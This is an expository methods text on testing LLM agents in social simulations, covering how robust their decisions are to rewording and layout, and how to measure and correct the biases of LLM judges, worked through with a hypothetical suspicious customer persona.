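Vaid and Whillans found the same weakness in models of all sizes, and changing the temperature or the instructions didn't help. But every model read the same LLM-written accounts, which may partly explain the weakness. If the accounts described a terrible day in much the same tone as a good one, no reader could have reacted strongly.

The same calculation works for Lin. A researcher rates how provocative the feed is in each round, subtracts Lin's average anger from its anger in that round, and correlates the differences with the ratings across many rounds and agents. Lin can then be calm when the feed is full of recipes and angry about a leaked kitchen video, and still count as the same suspicious person.

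## Measuring whether decisions survive rewording of the same situation

Lin could stay suspicious for a whole run and still make decisions that depend on incidental wording in the prompt. Some of what looks like Lin's judgement would then come from the researcher's choice of words.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that rewording a prompt can affect a whole simulation. The study had LLM agents exchange opinions that should have changed as in DeGroot's or Hegselmann and Krause's model, and measured the error as the difference between the simulated opinions and those the formula gives. The error depended heavily on the prompt, and even small changes in wording or whitespace affected it.

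They defined sensitivity as the difference between the errors of two prompts, which can miss a change in the opinions themselves. If one prompt makes every opinion 0.1 too high and the other makes them 0.1 too low, the errors are equal and the sensitivity is zero, although the opinions differ by 0.2. For Lin, no formula gives a right comment from which to calculate an error, so the researcher has to compare Lin's choices under the two wordings directly.

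### Which changes count as equivalent

A researcher can paraphrase a post, change the layout of the prompt, put items in a different order or rename labels. Whether any of these is an equivalent perturbation depends a lot on whether a real user would see the change too:

| Change | Would a real user see it? | Should Lin's choices stay the same? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The persona is a table instead of a paragraph | No | Yes |
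| The list of possible actions starts with "repost" instead of "like" | Hardly | Yes |
| "Critics accuse restaurant chain" becomes "Restaurant chain faces accusations" | Yes | Yes, if readers find no difference in meaning |
| The commenter "User A" becomes "Mei" | Yes | Doubtful, since a name suggests a gender and a background |
| The same ten posts appear in a different order | Yes | Doubtful, since people may stop scrolling before the end |
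| Posts now have timestamps | Yes | Doubtful, since Lin may learn that the accusation is a week old |
| One post is missing | Yes | No, since Lin has different evidence |

The order of the feed is the hardest of these. Someone who scrolls from the top may comment on the third post and never reach the ninth, so moving the accusation down the feed could change what a real user does. Order is therefore part of the situation if the simulation is meant to model scrolling, but a reaction to order is an artefact if every agent is supposed to have read all ten posts. The researcher has to decide before the test which of these applies.

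POSIM's robustness test sometimes removed a post, which is never safe, even if the post looks trivial. For example, Lin learns from a joke about the chain's soup that other people are mocking the chain too.

Whether two wordings are equivalent also depends on the decision. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested programs that classify tweets as positive or negative. They replaced "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba. The edited tweet is just as positive, so the program's answer should stay the same. But an agent deciding whether to book the flight could reasonably change its decision, because the edit changes the destination.

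Some studies use "robustness" for tests that change the meaning of the prompt. In SimulateBench, Xiao and colleagues replaced a character's age, surname, race or education, updated the correct answers to match, and measured how much the model's accuracy varied. This tests whether a model handles different profiles equally well. It provides little evidence about decision robustness, because a character whose age changes from 10 to 30 ought to make different choices.

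### Asking people before running the agent

The researcher is badly placed to judge whether two versions mean the same thing, because they wrote both and know what they are supposed to mean. For example, some readers will find a headline about "food prepared in advance" much less damning than one about "pre-prepared food", even though the phrases look interchangeable, because a cook who chops vegetables in the morning has also prepared food in advance.

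A small check with human readers can catch this:

1. Show readers both versions and ask what someone who saw only one of them would know or suspect that someone who saw only the other would not.
2. Show other readers a single version and ask factual questions, such as who is making the accusation and whether the chain has admitted anything.
3. Mix in a few pairs that clearly differ, such as "accused of" and "admits". Readers who miss these aren't reading closely.
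4. Rewrite or drop every pair in which readers find a relevant difference.

All this should happen before the agent sees any of the material, because researchers who know which paraphrases changed Lin's choice may be tempted to decide that those paraphrases weren't really equivalent. A clean result from a few readers doesn't prove equivalence, since even if none of 30 readers notices a difference, the true share who would notice one could be as high as 12%.

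It's best to change one thing at a time and write several versions of each change. An LLM can draft the paraphrases, but someone has to check the tone as well as the facts, because changing "furious customers" to "concerned customers" alters Lin's evidence about how others feel.

### Subtracting the disagreement that was there anyway

The raw rate at which Lin's choices differ between wordings includes the repeat-run disagreement, which has to come off first.

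Let $p_i$ be the probability of action $i$ under the original wording and $q_i$ its probability under the new one. One run of each wording produces the same action with probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$, so the disagreement across wordings is $1 - \sum_i p_i q_i$. Within the two wordings, the disagreements are $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ and $1 - \sum_i q_i^2$. Subtracting the average of these two gives the excess disagreement:

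$$E = \Big(1 - \sum_i p_i q_i\Big) - \frac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\Big) + \Big(1 - \sum_i q_i^2\Big)\Big] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

The ones cancel, leaving half the sum of $p_i^2 - 2p_iq_i + q_i^2$ over the actions. The excess is therefore zero exactly when the two wordings lead to the same probabilities. It reaches 1 if Lin always takes one action under the first wording and always takes a different one under the second.

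Suppose Lin comments, likes or scrolls past with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under the original headline, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under the paraphrase:

| Comparison | Chance of the same action | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original and paraphrase | 0.35 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Original, run twice | 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Paraphrase, run twice | 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42 | 0.58 |

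The average disagreement within a wording is 0.52, so the excess is 0.56 − 0.52 = 0.04. Reporting only that 56% of decisions differed between the wordings would make Lin seem very sensitive to wording, when nearly all of that disagreement is ordinary randomness.

But 0.04 also makes the change look smaller than it is, because the formula squares the differences. Lin's chance of commenting fell by 20 percentage points, which could matter a great deal in a simulation with a thousand similar users. I would report the change in each action's probability next to the excess.

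Estimating the excess from a few runs needs the same care as estimating the repeat-run disagreement, because putting observed shares into the formula on the right counts chance differences between the two samples as real. On average, this adds the within-wording disagreement divided by the number of runs per wording to the estimate. With ten runs per wording, that is 0.52 / 10 = 0.052, more than the true excess of 0.04. Counting disagreements between pairs of different runs, both within and across wordings, avoids the problem. The estimate may then be slightly negative, which means there is no sign of an effect.

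A permutation test can check whether chance could explain the difference between an agent's answers to the original and reworded prompts. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test of this kind. The researcher collects several answers to each prompt, measures how much the two sets differ, then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets and measures again. If hardly any shuffle produces a difference as large as the original one, chance is a poor explanation. The shuffling needs no further calls to the model.

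Rauba and colleagues measure how similar whole texts are, and they compare the similarity between answers to different prompts only with the similarity among answers to the original prompt. For actions, which either match or don't, that would be a mistake because it can miss a real change in behavior. Suppose an agent comments half the time under the original wording and always under the paraphrase. Two runs of the original disagree half the time, as do one run of each wording, so the comparison shows no effect. Disagreement within each wording is 0.5 for the original and 0 for the paraphrase, which averages 0.25. Disagreement between the wordings exceeds that average by 0.25.

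### Distributions or single choices?

If the claim is about how many agents like Lin will comment, the researcher should run each wording many times and compare the distributions of choices. About 90 runs per wording give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the probability of commenting from 0.7 to 0.5. Comparing a single run of each wording makes sense when the agent nearly always makes the same choice on identical input, or when the researcher wants to read the two decision chains side by side and find the step where they diverge.

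A compromise for testing many situations is to run each of two wordings twice. This takes four calls per situation and gives two pairs of decisions within wordings and four pairs across them. A single situation gives almost no information, but the average over a few hundred is an unbiased estimate of how much more often decisions differ across wordings than within them.

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 social media users who discussed AI regulation for 15 rounds without changing their positions. They wrote the personas either as bullet points, with the user's position as a number from −2 to 2, or as prose, with the position in words. With GPT-5.2, the same agent in the same round chose the same type of action under both formats in 99.7% of cases, but replied to or reposted the same user in only 55.1%. For DeepSeek V4 Flash,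 the figures were 66.3% and 14.4%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because there are no matching figures for two runs with identical personas. The measure also counts two decisions without a target as a disagreement. Once some agents choose differently in round 1, their neighbours see different posts in round 2, so the later inputs are no longer equivalent.

The averages over 30 pairs of runs show that the layout mattered, which the 55.1% does not. With prose personas, GPT-5.2's agents aimed 5.15 percentage points more of their activity at users with a different position (95% confidence interval 4.22 to 6.07), and the network of replies and reposts was clearly less divided by opinion by the end.

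### One persona in three layouts

The most dramatic results come from a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Ye and colleagues gave both players the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. It was a paragraph, a list of bullet points or a table. They ran each condition 30 times. These are the changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points:

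| Change of layout | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph to bullet points | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Paragraph to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullet points to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

With GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0% when bullet points replaced the paragraph. Depending on the layout they used, researchers would have concluded either that LLM agents are reliably cooperative or that they are mostly selfish. In their earlier position paper, Ye and colleagues reported effects of 76, about 77, about 36 and about 1 points for the four models. The DeepSeek figure covers only the switch to bullet points, and the table had a larger effect on that model.

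Layout may not explain the whole effect, because the paragraph version also differs slightly in wording from the other two. It mentions "staying competitive" in passing at the end, while the bullet points and the table both have "Stay strategic and competitive" as a separate instruction. The bottom row is the cleanest comparison, because the bullet points and the table contain the same four instructions, apart from the table's labels. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each still respond very differently to these two formats, so layout must be responsible for much of their reaction. Gemini 2.5 Flash responds alike to both, so its 36-point difference with the paragraph version may well come from the wording. Neither paper reports a check with human readers.

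The results also support testing more than two versions. Someone who compared only the paragraph and table versions would have found a difference of 1.2 points for GPT-5.2 and called the model robust.

Even that conclusion would have held only for two copies of the model playing each other. Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs, which always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or copied the model's previous move. Against these opponents, switching the persona from a paragraph to a table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 58.9 points on average. According to the position paper, the table persona earned 2.00 points more per round than the paragraph persona against the program that always cooperates. This is the largest possible gap, since defecting against that program earns 5 points per round and cooperating earns 3, so the table persona must have defected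 in every round and the paragraph persona must have always cooperated.

By contrast, the effect of bullet points on GPT-5.2 grew from 27.1 points against the programs to 75.2 between two copies of the model, perhaps because one defection provokes the next. For DeepSeek V3.2, it shrank from 10.1 points to 1.3. Interaction can therefore magnify or shrink the effect of a layout.

Unreadable answers could have contributed to the drop, because the program recorded a defection when it couldn't read an answer after one retry. A layout that led to messier answers would therefore have lowered recorded cooperation. But the output instructions were the same in every version, so this is unlikely to explain a drop of 75 points.

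Memory format had little effect by comparison. Ye and colleagues showed players the history of the game as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference between formats was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash's difference of 13.8 points was not statistically significant, but 30 runs are too few to rule out an effect.

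Describing the game differently mattered more for GPT-5.2. When the instructions framed the choice as cooperating "fairly" or exploiting the other player, its cooperation rate was 19.3 percentage points higher than under the standard description. A reworded version can easily stop being equivalent to the original. A third description, in terms of risk, calls cooperation the safer choice, although a cooperator can end a round with nothing and a defector always gets at least 1 point.

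### From a sensitive result to a verdict on the claim

To help researchers choose what to vary, Ye and colleagues sorted the options into a taxonomy called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). One half, TRAILS-D, covers the design of the simulation in eight dimensions: the model, the agents' attributes, their inner states, their memory, the rules of interaction, any interventions, the environment, and the size and make-up of the population. The other half, TRAILS-R, covers how the same design reaches the model as text:

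| Dimension of TRAILS-R | Example from the taxonomy | Example for Lin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representational format | Prose or bullet points | Persona as a paragraph or a table |
| Instruction hierarchy | Update the opinion and then reply, or the reverse | "Stay in character" before or after the feed |
| Linguistic framing | Agents A and B, or Alice and Bob | "Critics accuse" or "faces accusations" |
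| Context representation | History as a transcript or a list | Lin's memories as sentences or a table |
| Interaction sequencing | Which agent speaks first | Whether Lin or a friend comments first |

TRAILS-R is a useful list of ideas, but not all the changes it lists keep the situation the same. If an agent replies before it updates its opinion, it can't use the new opinion in the reply. If Lin's friend comments first, Lin has one more comment to read. Other examples in the taxonomy replace "Left" with "Democrat", or shorten the full history to the last three turns, which removes information. Each of these changes still needs the check with human readers.

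The Social Simulation Audit Card then connects the results to a claim. Its central question is whether a change is relevant to the context, which means that it has a counterpart in human behaviour or social theory. Whether most of a user's neighbours share the user's opinion is relevant to a claim about echo chambers. Whether the persona is a table is not. The card has four possible verdicts, here for the claim that users like Lin answer an evasive company statement with criticism more often than with silence:

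| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | The claim holds in all tested versions, and the tests were broad and precise enough | Criticism is more common in every layout, wording and feed order |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only under some of the relevant conditions | It holds only if the statement is near the top of the feed |
| Implementation-sensitive | An irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion | It holds for personas in paragraphs but not in tables |
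| Inconclusive | The tests were too few or too imprecise | Each version ran only three times |

The claim that GPT-5.2's agents cooperate stably in the Prisoner's Dilemma is rated "implementation-sensitive", and a drop of 75 points strongly supports that rating.

Whether a smaller effect matters depends on a tolerance that the researcher has to set in advance; otherwise the verdict is subjective. The 6.2-point effect of memory format is statistically significant, but it would not overturn a claim of "at least 80% cooperation". The position paper judged the presence of echo chambers to be scope-limited, because the share of interactions between like-minded users was below half in the least clustered network (46%) and above half in the other two (about 54%). The later paper judged the same kind of claim inconclusive, because nobody had specified what would count as an echo chamber.

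An audit's results can also be unstable. In the position paper, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five significantly strengthened the division by opinion, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the later paper, making agents active more often had a significant effect, while showing them more posts did not. Neither paper explains the reversal, so I'd want a replication before relying on either result.

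### The agent that passes by never changing

The agent that posts "Show us the kitchen" no matter what it reads has an excess disagreement of zero, as does an agent that always scrolls past.

Milder versions of the problem are likely in practice. In Wu and colleagues' review, most of the studies that measured variety found less of it in LLM agents than in people. A model that gives nearly every agent the same typical response will often look robust, because it takes a large change to alter that response.

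A robustness test therefore needs a second test alongside it, in which a relevant fact changes and the choice should change too. CheckList, the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, includes both an invariance test, in which an edit should leave the output unchanged, and a directional expectation test, in which the output should move in a known direction or at least not in the wrong one. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline should not make a program rate the tweet as more positive. They took the idea from metamorphic testing of ordinary software, which checks the relation between two outputs and so can be used without knowing the correct output. This makes it suitable for Lin, because nobody knows the correct comment about a restaurant.

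Using only one of these tests is misleading, because a model can be much better at ignoring a change that doesn't matter than at responding to one that does. Two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, had to judge whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. When the testers changed a name in both questions, the answer should have stayed the same, but BERT failed in 11.8% of cases and RoBERTa in 9.4%. When they changed the name in only one question, the two questions no longer matched, but BERT still judged them to match in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%.

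For Lin, the relevant edit should be about as small as the paraphrase. "Restaurant chain accused of serving pre-prepared food" can become "Restaurant chain cleared of serving pre-prepared food", which should make sceptical comments less common, though a suspicious user may still write some. Here are invented results for three agents:

| Agent | Sceptical comments, original | Reworded | "Cleared of" | Change from rewording | Change from the new fact |
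| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin | 70% | 65% | 30% | −5 | −40 |
| "Show us the kitchen" agent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Jumpy agent | 70% | 40% | 35% | −30 | −35 |

Only Lin passes both tests. The jumpy agent responds to the new fact almost as strongly as Lin does, but it responds nearly as strongly to any rewording, so its reaction isn't evidence that it understood the news. This test, unlike the belief swap, changes the feed, so the change has to pass through the whole decision chain.

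### People react to wording too

It would be strange to require a simulated person to make the same choice however a situation is worded, because real people don't. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group could either save 200 for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group was given the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the certain option.

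With two options, the excess disagreement is the square of the change in probability, so people score 0.50² = 0.25. Agents that represent these people faithfully should score about the same, and their choices should shift in the same direction. A group of agents that chose the certain option 72% of the time in both versions would be perfectly robust but would badly misrepresent how people choose in the second version.

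The versions are arguably not quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, and a hopeful reader might assume that some of them survive too. If anything, this helps justify agents whose choices change with the wording. If people read more into a phrase than its literal content, an agent that stands for them should too.

The right standard therefore depends on whether real customers would see the change. Real customers have no written persona, so any change in Lin's decisions caused by the layout of the persona is an error, and the target is zero. Real customers do read the headline, so changing it should affect Lin's decisions the same way it affects theirs. This matches the audit card, which counts the description of the game as relevant to the context and the layout of the persona as irrelevant.

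To find out how much rewording should change the agents' decisions, a researcher can show each wording to a different group of real people and ask what they would do or, better, observe what they do. New material is best, since a model may recognise Tversky and Kahneman's problem. Suppose 30% of real customers write a sceptical comment under the headline "Critics accuse restaurant chain" and 22% do under "Restaurant chain faces accusations". If the agents' rate falls from 31% to 24%, their drop of 7 points is close to the human drop of 8. Agents that stay at 30% under both headlines would get a better robustness score but simulate the customers slightly less well.

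## Using a language model as judge, and checking the judge

To count Lin's sceptical comments under two headlines, someone has to decide which comments are sceptical. With 500 agents and 12 rounds, there could be 6,000 comments to classify per headline, so researchers usually use an LLM judge. The judge's mistakes then become part of the result, and running more agents doesn't remove them.

### What to leave to a program

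Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, reviewed 122 papers on role-playing agents. They describe automatic metrics as efficient but poor at capturing qualities such as persona consistency. Human raters understand characters better but are expensive and subjective. LLM judges are fast but don't always match human judgement.

It therefore makes sense to use a program for everything that requires no interpretation:

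| Check | A program can compute | A judge or a person has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief-to-action consistency | Whether every step is present, and whether the action and target match the plan | Whether each step follows from the one before |
| Personality stability | Questionnaire scores, and how often Lin comments on companies' posts | Whether a comment sounds suspicious, and which persona fits it best |
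| Decision robustness | Whether the action or target changed, and the repeat-run disagreement | Whether two comments express the same attitude |

When a score needs both judgement and calculation, the language model's part should be small. If it only labels each comment as sceptical or not, and a program calculates the rates, a person can check any label against the comment. They couldn't check a single rating of 0.66 for a whole run in the same way.

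### Preparing the judge

A rubric is the list of criteria that the judge applies. "Is the agent's behaviour psychologically well grounded?" is a bad criterion because two careful readers could look for entirely different things. For Lin, these would be better:

- Does the comment question something the company has said or done? Quote the words.
- Does the comment thank or defend the company without irony? Quote the words.
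- Does the recorded belief give Lin a reason for the recorded desire? Name the reason.

The judge answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell". A program can confirm that the quoted words really appear in the comment.

Concrete criteria help, but some qualities remain hard to rate. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people applied an LLM judge's checklist to 100 pairs of responses without knowing which response came from a model with a persona. The judge's scores correlated with each person's at 0.87 to 0.91 on how well a response embodied the persona, but at only 0.60 to 0.63 on whether the model stayed consistent across turns. On consistency, the three people agreed with each other even less than with the judge. The paper suggests that embodiment is easier to rate because a written persona gives raters something definite to compare the response with.

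The next step is to hide which method produced each record. Even with the method's name removed, the judge can tell records apart if one has fields labelled "desire" and "intention" and the other is a bare comment. The judge should therefore see the same template for every method, with texts of similar length. It's better to give all methods the same word limit from the start than to shorten the longer texts afterwards, which could remove the reason that makes a decision sensible.

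Researchers should also use judges from several model families and report each judge's results as well as the average, because families can disagree a lot about role-play. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.47 on 100 role-play samples.

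Finally, people have to label a sample. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) is a good example. Five PhD students received the same instructions as the judge and didn't know which conversations were simulated. Labellers also shouldn't see the judge's answers. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases people towards agreeing with it.

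### Measuring agreement between raters

The intraclass correlation, used earlier for variation between people, also measures agreement between raters. When several judges rate the same agents, the ratings vary because the agents differ, because some judges are more generous than others, and because of everything else, such as a judge misreading one comment. The intraclass correlation is the share that comes from the agents:

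$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{agents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{agents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Suppose one judge rates the suspicion of four agents as 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another rates them as 4, 6, 8 and 10. The ordinary correlation is 1, although the judges never give the same agent the same score. The agents' average ratings are 3, 5, 7 and 9, which have a variance of 6.67. The judges' averages are 5 and 7, with a variance of 2, and nothing else varies. The ICC is the agents' share of the total variance, which is 6.67 / 8.67, or 0.77.

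Some versions of the ICC ignore differences in generosity between raters, which would give 1 in this example. Others measure the reliability of all the raters' average instead of a single rater's scores, which also raises the figure. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) uses a version that does both, so its figures aren't comparable with the ones below. Differences in generosity matter whenever the score itself matters, for example if agents need at least 6 to pass. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 LLM judges with people, found that a high correlation did not guarantee close agreement.

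The ICC also depends on how much the agents differ. If all the agents were suspicious customers and the variance between them were 1 instead of 6.67, the same two judges would have an ICC of 1 / 3, or 0.33, even though their judging was no worse.

Both points matter for interpreting the ratings of ADHD traits in *Stable Personas*. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used the stricter version of the ICC, which counts differences in generosity and describes a single rater:

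| What the raters read | Who is compared | ICC | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,473 descriptions of a workday | Three LLM judges | 0.90 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Conversations up to turn 6 | Three LLM judges | 0.83 | 0.51–0.92 |
| Conversations up to turn 12 | Three LLM judges | 0.75 | 0.38–0.87 |
| Conversations up to turn 18 | Three LLM judges | 0.69 | 0.32–0.84 |
| 20 descriptions of a workday | Three LLM judges | 0.87 | 0.55–0.95 |
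| The same 20 | Five psychologists | 0.92 | 0.85–0.96 |
| The same 20 | Average of the LLMs and average of the psychologists | 0.95 | 0.57–0.99 |

Agreement between the judges fell from 0.83 to 0.69 as the conversations went on. Part of the reason is that agents with strong or moderate traits came to show them less, which made the agents more alike. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that this accounts for a bit under half of the fall. The rest would come from judges disagreeing more about the same conversation.

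Averaging the three judges' scores raises the ICC from 0.69 for a single judge to 0.87, according to the same formula used for averaging several moments of a person's behaviour. But averaging only reduces errors that the judges don't share.

### Agreeing judges can all be wrong

Three LLMs trained on similar text may share a stereotype of a distracted person. Their ratings of who sounds distracted would then agree closely, even if a psychologist would rate the same people differently. All three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) were also among the seven models that played the personas, so each rated some of its own output.

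Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues recognise that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, so they brought in the psychologists. The result of 0.95 is encouraging, but 20 descriptions are very few, and the interval of 0.57 to 0.99 runs from mediocre to nearly perfect agreement. The sample also ranged from agents with no symptoms to agents with severe ones, which makes a high ICC easier to reach.

More importantly, the 20 texts the psychologists rated were single descriptions of a workday, written by Claude and Gemini, rather than the 18-turn conversations. The study's main finding, that personas fade during a conversation, therefore depends on the judges' ratings of conversations, which nobody had checked against human ratings. Having psychologists rate 20 conversations at turns 6 and 18 would have been a more useful check.

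### Order, length and familiar text

Judges that compare two texts often favour the text in one position, first or second. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall and in 78.8% for Gemma.

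Indecision alone can't explain this, because a judge that ignored the order and chose a particular answer with probability $p$ each time would contradict itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 50%. The models date from 2024 and ran in a compressed form, so better judges may be much less sensitive to order, but the test takes little compute and can be run on any judge. Researchers usually show each pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This removes the advantage of a position but also discards any real preference the judge had in those cases. When a judge has to pick Lin's persona out of ten, the program should shuffle the list each time.

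*TRACE Bench* (2026) lists a preference for longer text among the common risks of LLM judges. This bias is especially risky when comparing architectures, because three calls usually leave a longer record than one. A researcher can test for it by restating each of Lin's recorded reasons in a second sentence that adds nothing, then having the judge score both versions. If the padded version scores higher, the extra length is raising the score.

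A judge may also favour text from its own model or family, but this is difficult to measure because some models simply write better answers. Qwen judges gave Qwen's answers 0.16 more support than they gave other families' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Yi judges gave Yi's answers slightly less. Qwen looks biased and Yi looks fair. But the other judges also liked Qwen's answers and disliked Yi's. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges rated the same family:

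| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 |

Judges from all four families prefer answers from their own family, and the preference is now the same for Qwen and Yi, at 7.6 percentage points. No model judged its own answers, so the preference can't come from a model recognising its own writing. It may come from familiarity. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the judges, word for word, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

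This fits the result of Chae and colleagues, whose judges showed no overall preference for their own selections of story elements, where writing style couldn't play a role. Some judges looked biased at first, such as Kimi K2.6, which rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than others' on a 7-point scale. But nearly all the other judges rated Kimi's selections highly too.

Judges also make mistakes on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that got a question wrong may miss the error in any answer, not only its own. It proposes comparing how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a similar model, and counting only the difference as self-preference.

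Hiding names doesn't stop a judge from favoring its own answers when the text is familiar to it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%, and removing the rubric didn't weaken it.

This bias matters less when a study compares architectures that all run on the same model, because a judge from that model's family will probably favour all of them to a similar degree. It is more serious when a study ranks different models. What the judge rates also matters. In Latent Profiling, Mooney and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to judge conversations between agents from three model families, including Qwen3, but it rated how much the speakers agreed, not how well they spoke.

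### Can a judge tell who is in character?

The results on judging role-play are mixed. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models two lines of dialogue from novels, scripts and educational videos, told them who spoke the first, and asked them to choose who spoke the second, usually from four candidates with similar profiles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time. Twenty volunteers were right on 90.8% of a set of examples that DeepSeek-R1 had got confidently wrong.

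A judge needs a similar skill to recognise Lin among strangers. But the team had removed every example on which Qwen-Max gave the right answer a probability above 50%, so the models would do better on ordinary dialogue. The gap between models and people would probably shrink too, because the filter selected examples by how hard they were for a model, not for people.

Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, tested whether models choose the same reply as human annotators when two role-play dialogues differ only in the last message. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 matched the annotators 67.6% of the time overall and 66.2% on character consistency, and GPT-4o did about equally well. A small model they trained on human rankings reached 88.3% and 80.3% on the same measures. Training may have taught it these annotators' tastes as well as better judgement, but its results show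 that their preferences were predictable.

Judges can also miss plain contradictions. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) used 25 pairs of short stories that were identical except for one passage, which made a later sentence either sensible or contradictory. Six open models rated the coherence of each story from 1 to 7. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sensible stories 6.63 and the contradictory ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B separated them best, with 6.47 and 4.61.

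The models' internal states did distinguish the two versions at the contradictory sentence, but less clearly when a character violated a trait than when an event didn't fit the setting. People's reading times showed no such difference between the two kinds of contradiction. A personality judge has to detect violated traits. All six models are small or old, so the results may not apply to the best current judges, but they are a good reason not to use the agents' own 7-billion-parameter model as the judge to save money.

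Other studies are much more favourable:

| Study | Agreement between judge and people | Agreement between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *RoleFUZZER* (2026), any departure from the assigned role | 76.1% | 77.0% |
| *RoleFUZZER*, clear breaches of the role | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| *From Facts to Insights* (2026), quality of role-play | Correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 | Correlation of 0.88 |

A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is about as good as another human rater. Difficulty could explain why these results are good and others are bad, since both people and models find clear breaches easier to judge than subtle differences. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were roughly three times as inconsistent when the answers were close in quality, and that human judgements were also fragile on complex tasks.

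A judge's success in someone else's study is weak evidence that it will do well with Lin. A researcher can test the judge more directly by taking 50 sound decisions from Lin's log, making a copy of each with one broken link or one out-of-character comment, and mixing the copies with the originals. The researcher knows which decisions are broken and can check whether the judge finds them. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this test can rule out a bad judge but can't replace human labels.

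### Correcting a pass rate

If the judge gives each decision a pass or a fail, and people have labelled a sample, the researcher can correct the pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of sound decisions that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of unsound decisions that it fails. With $\theta$ as the true share of sound decisions, the share that the judge passes is

$$p = \text{sens} \cdot \theta + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - \theta)$$

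because some unsound decisions also pass. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If the judge passes 80% of Lin's decisions, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the estimated share of sound decisions is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. Out of 1,000 decisions, 727 would then be sound. The judge would pass 691 of those and 109 of the 273 unsound ones, for a total of 800, which matches the 80% pass rate.

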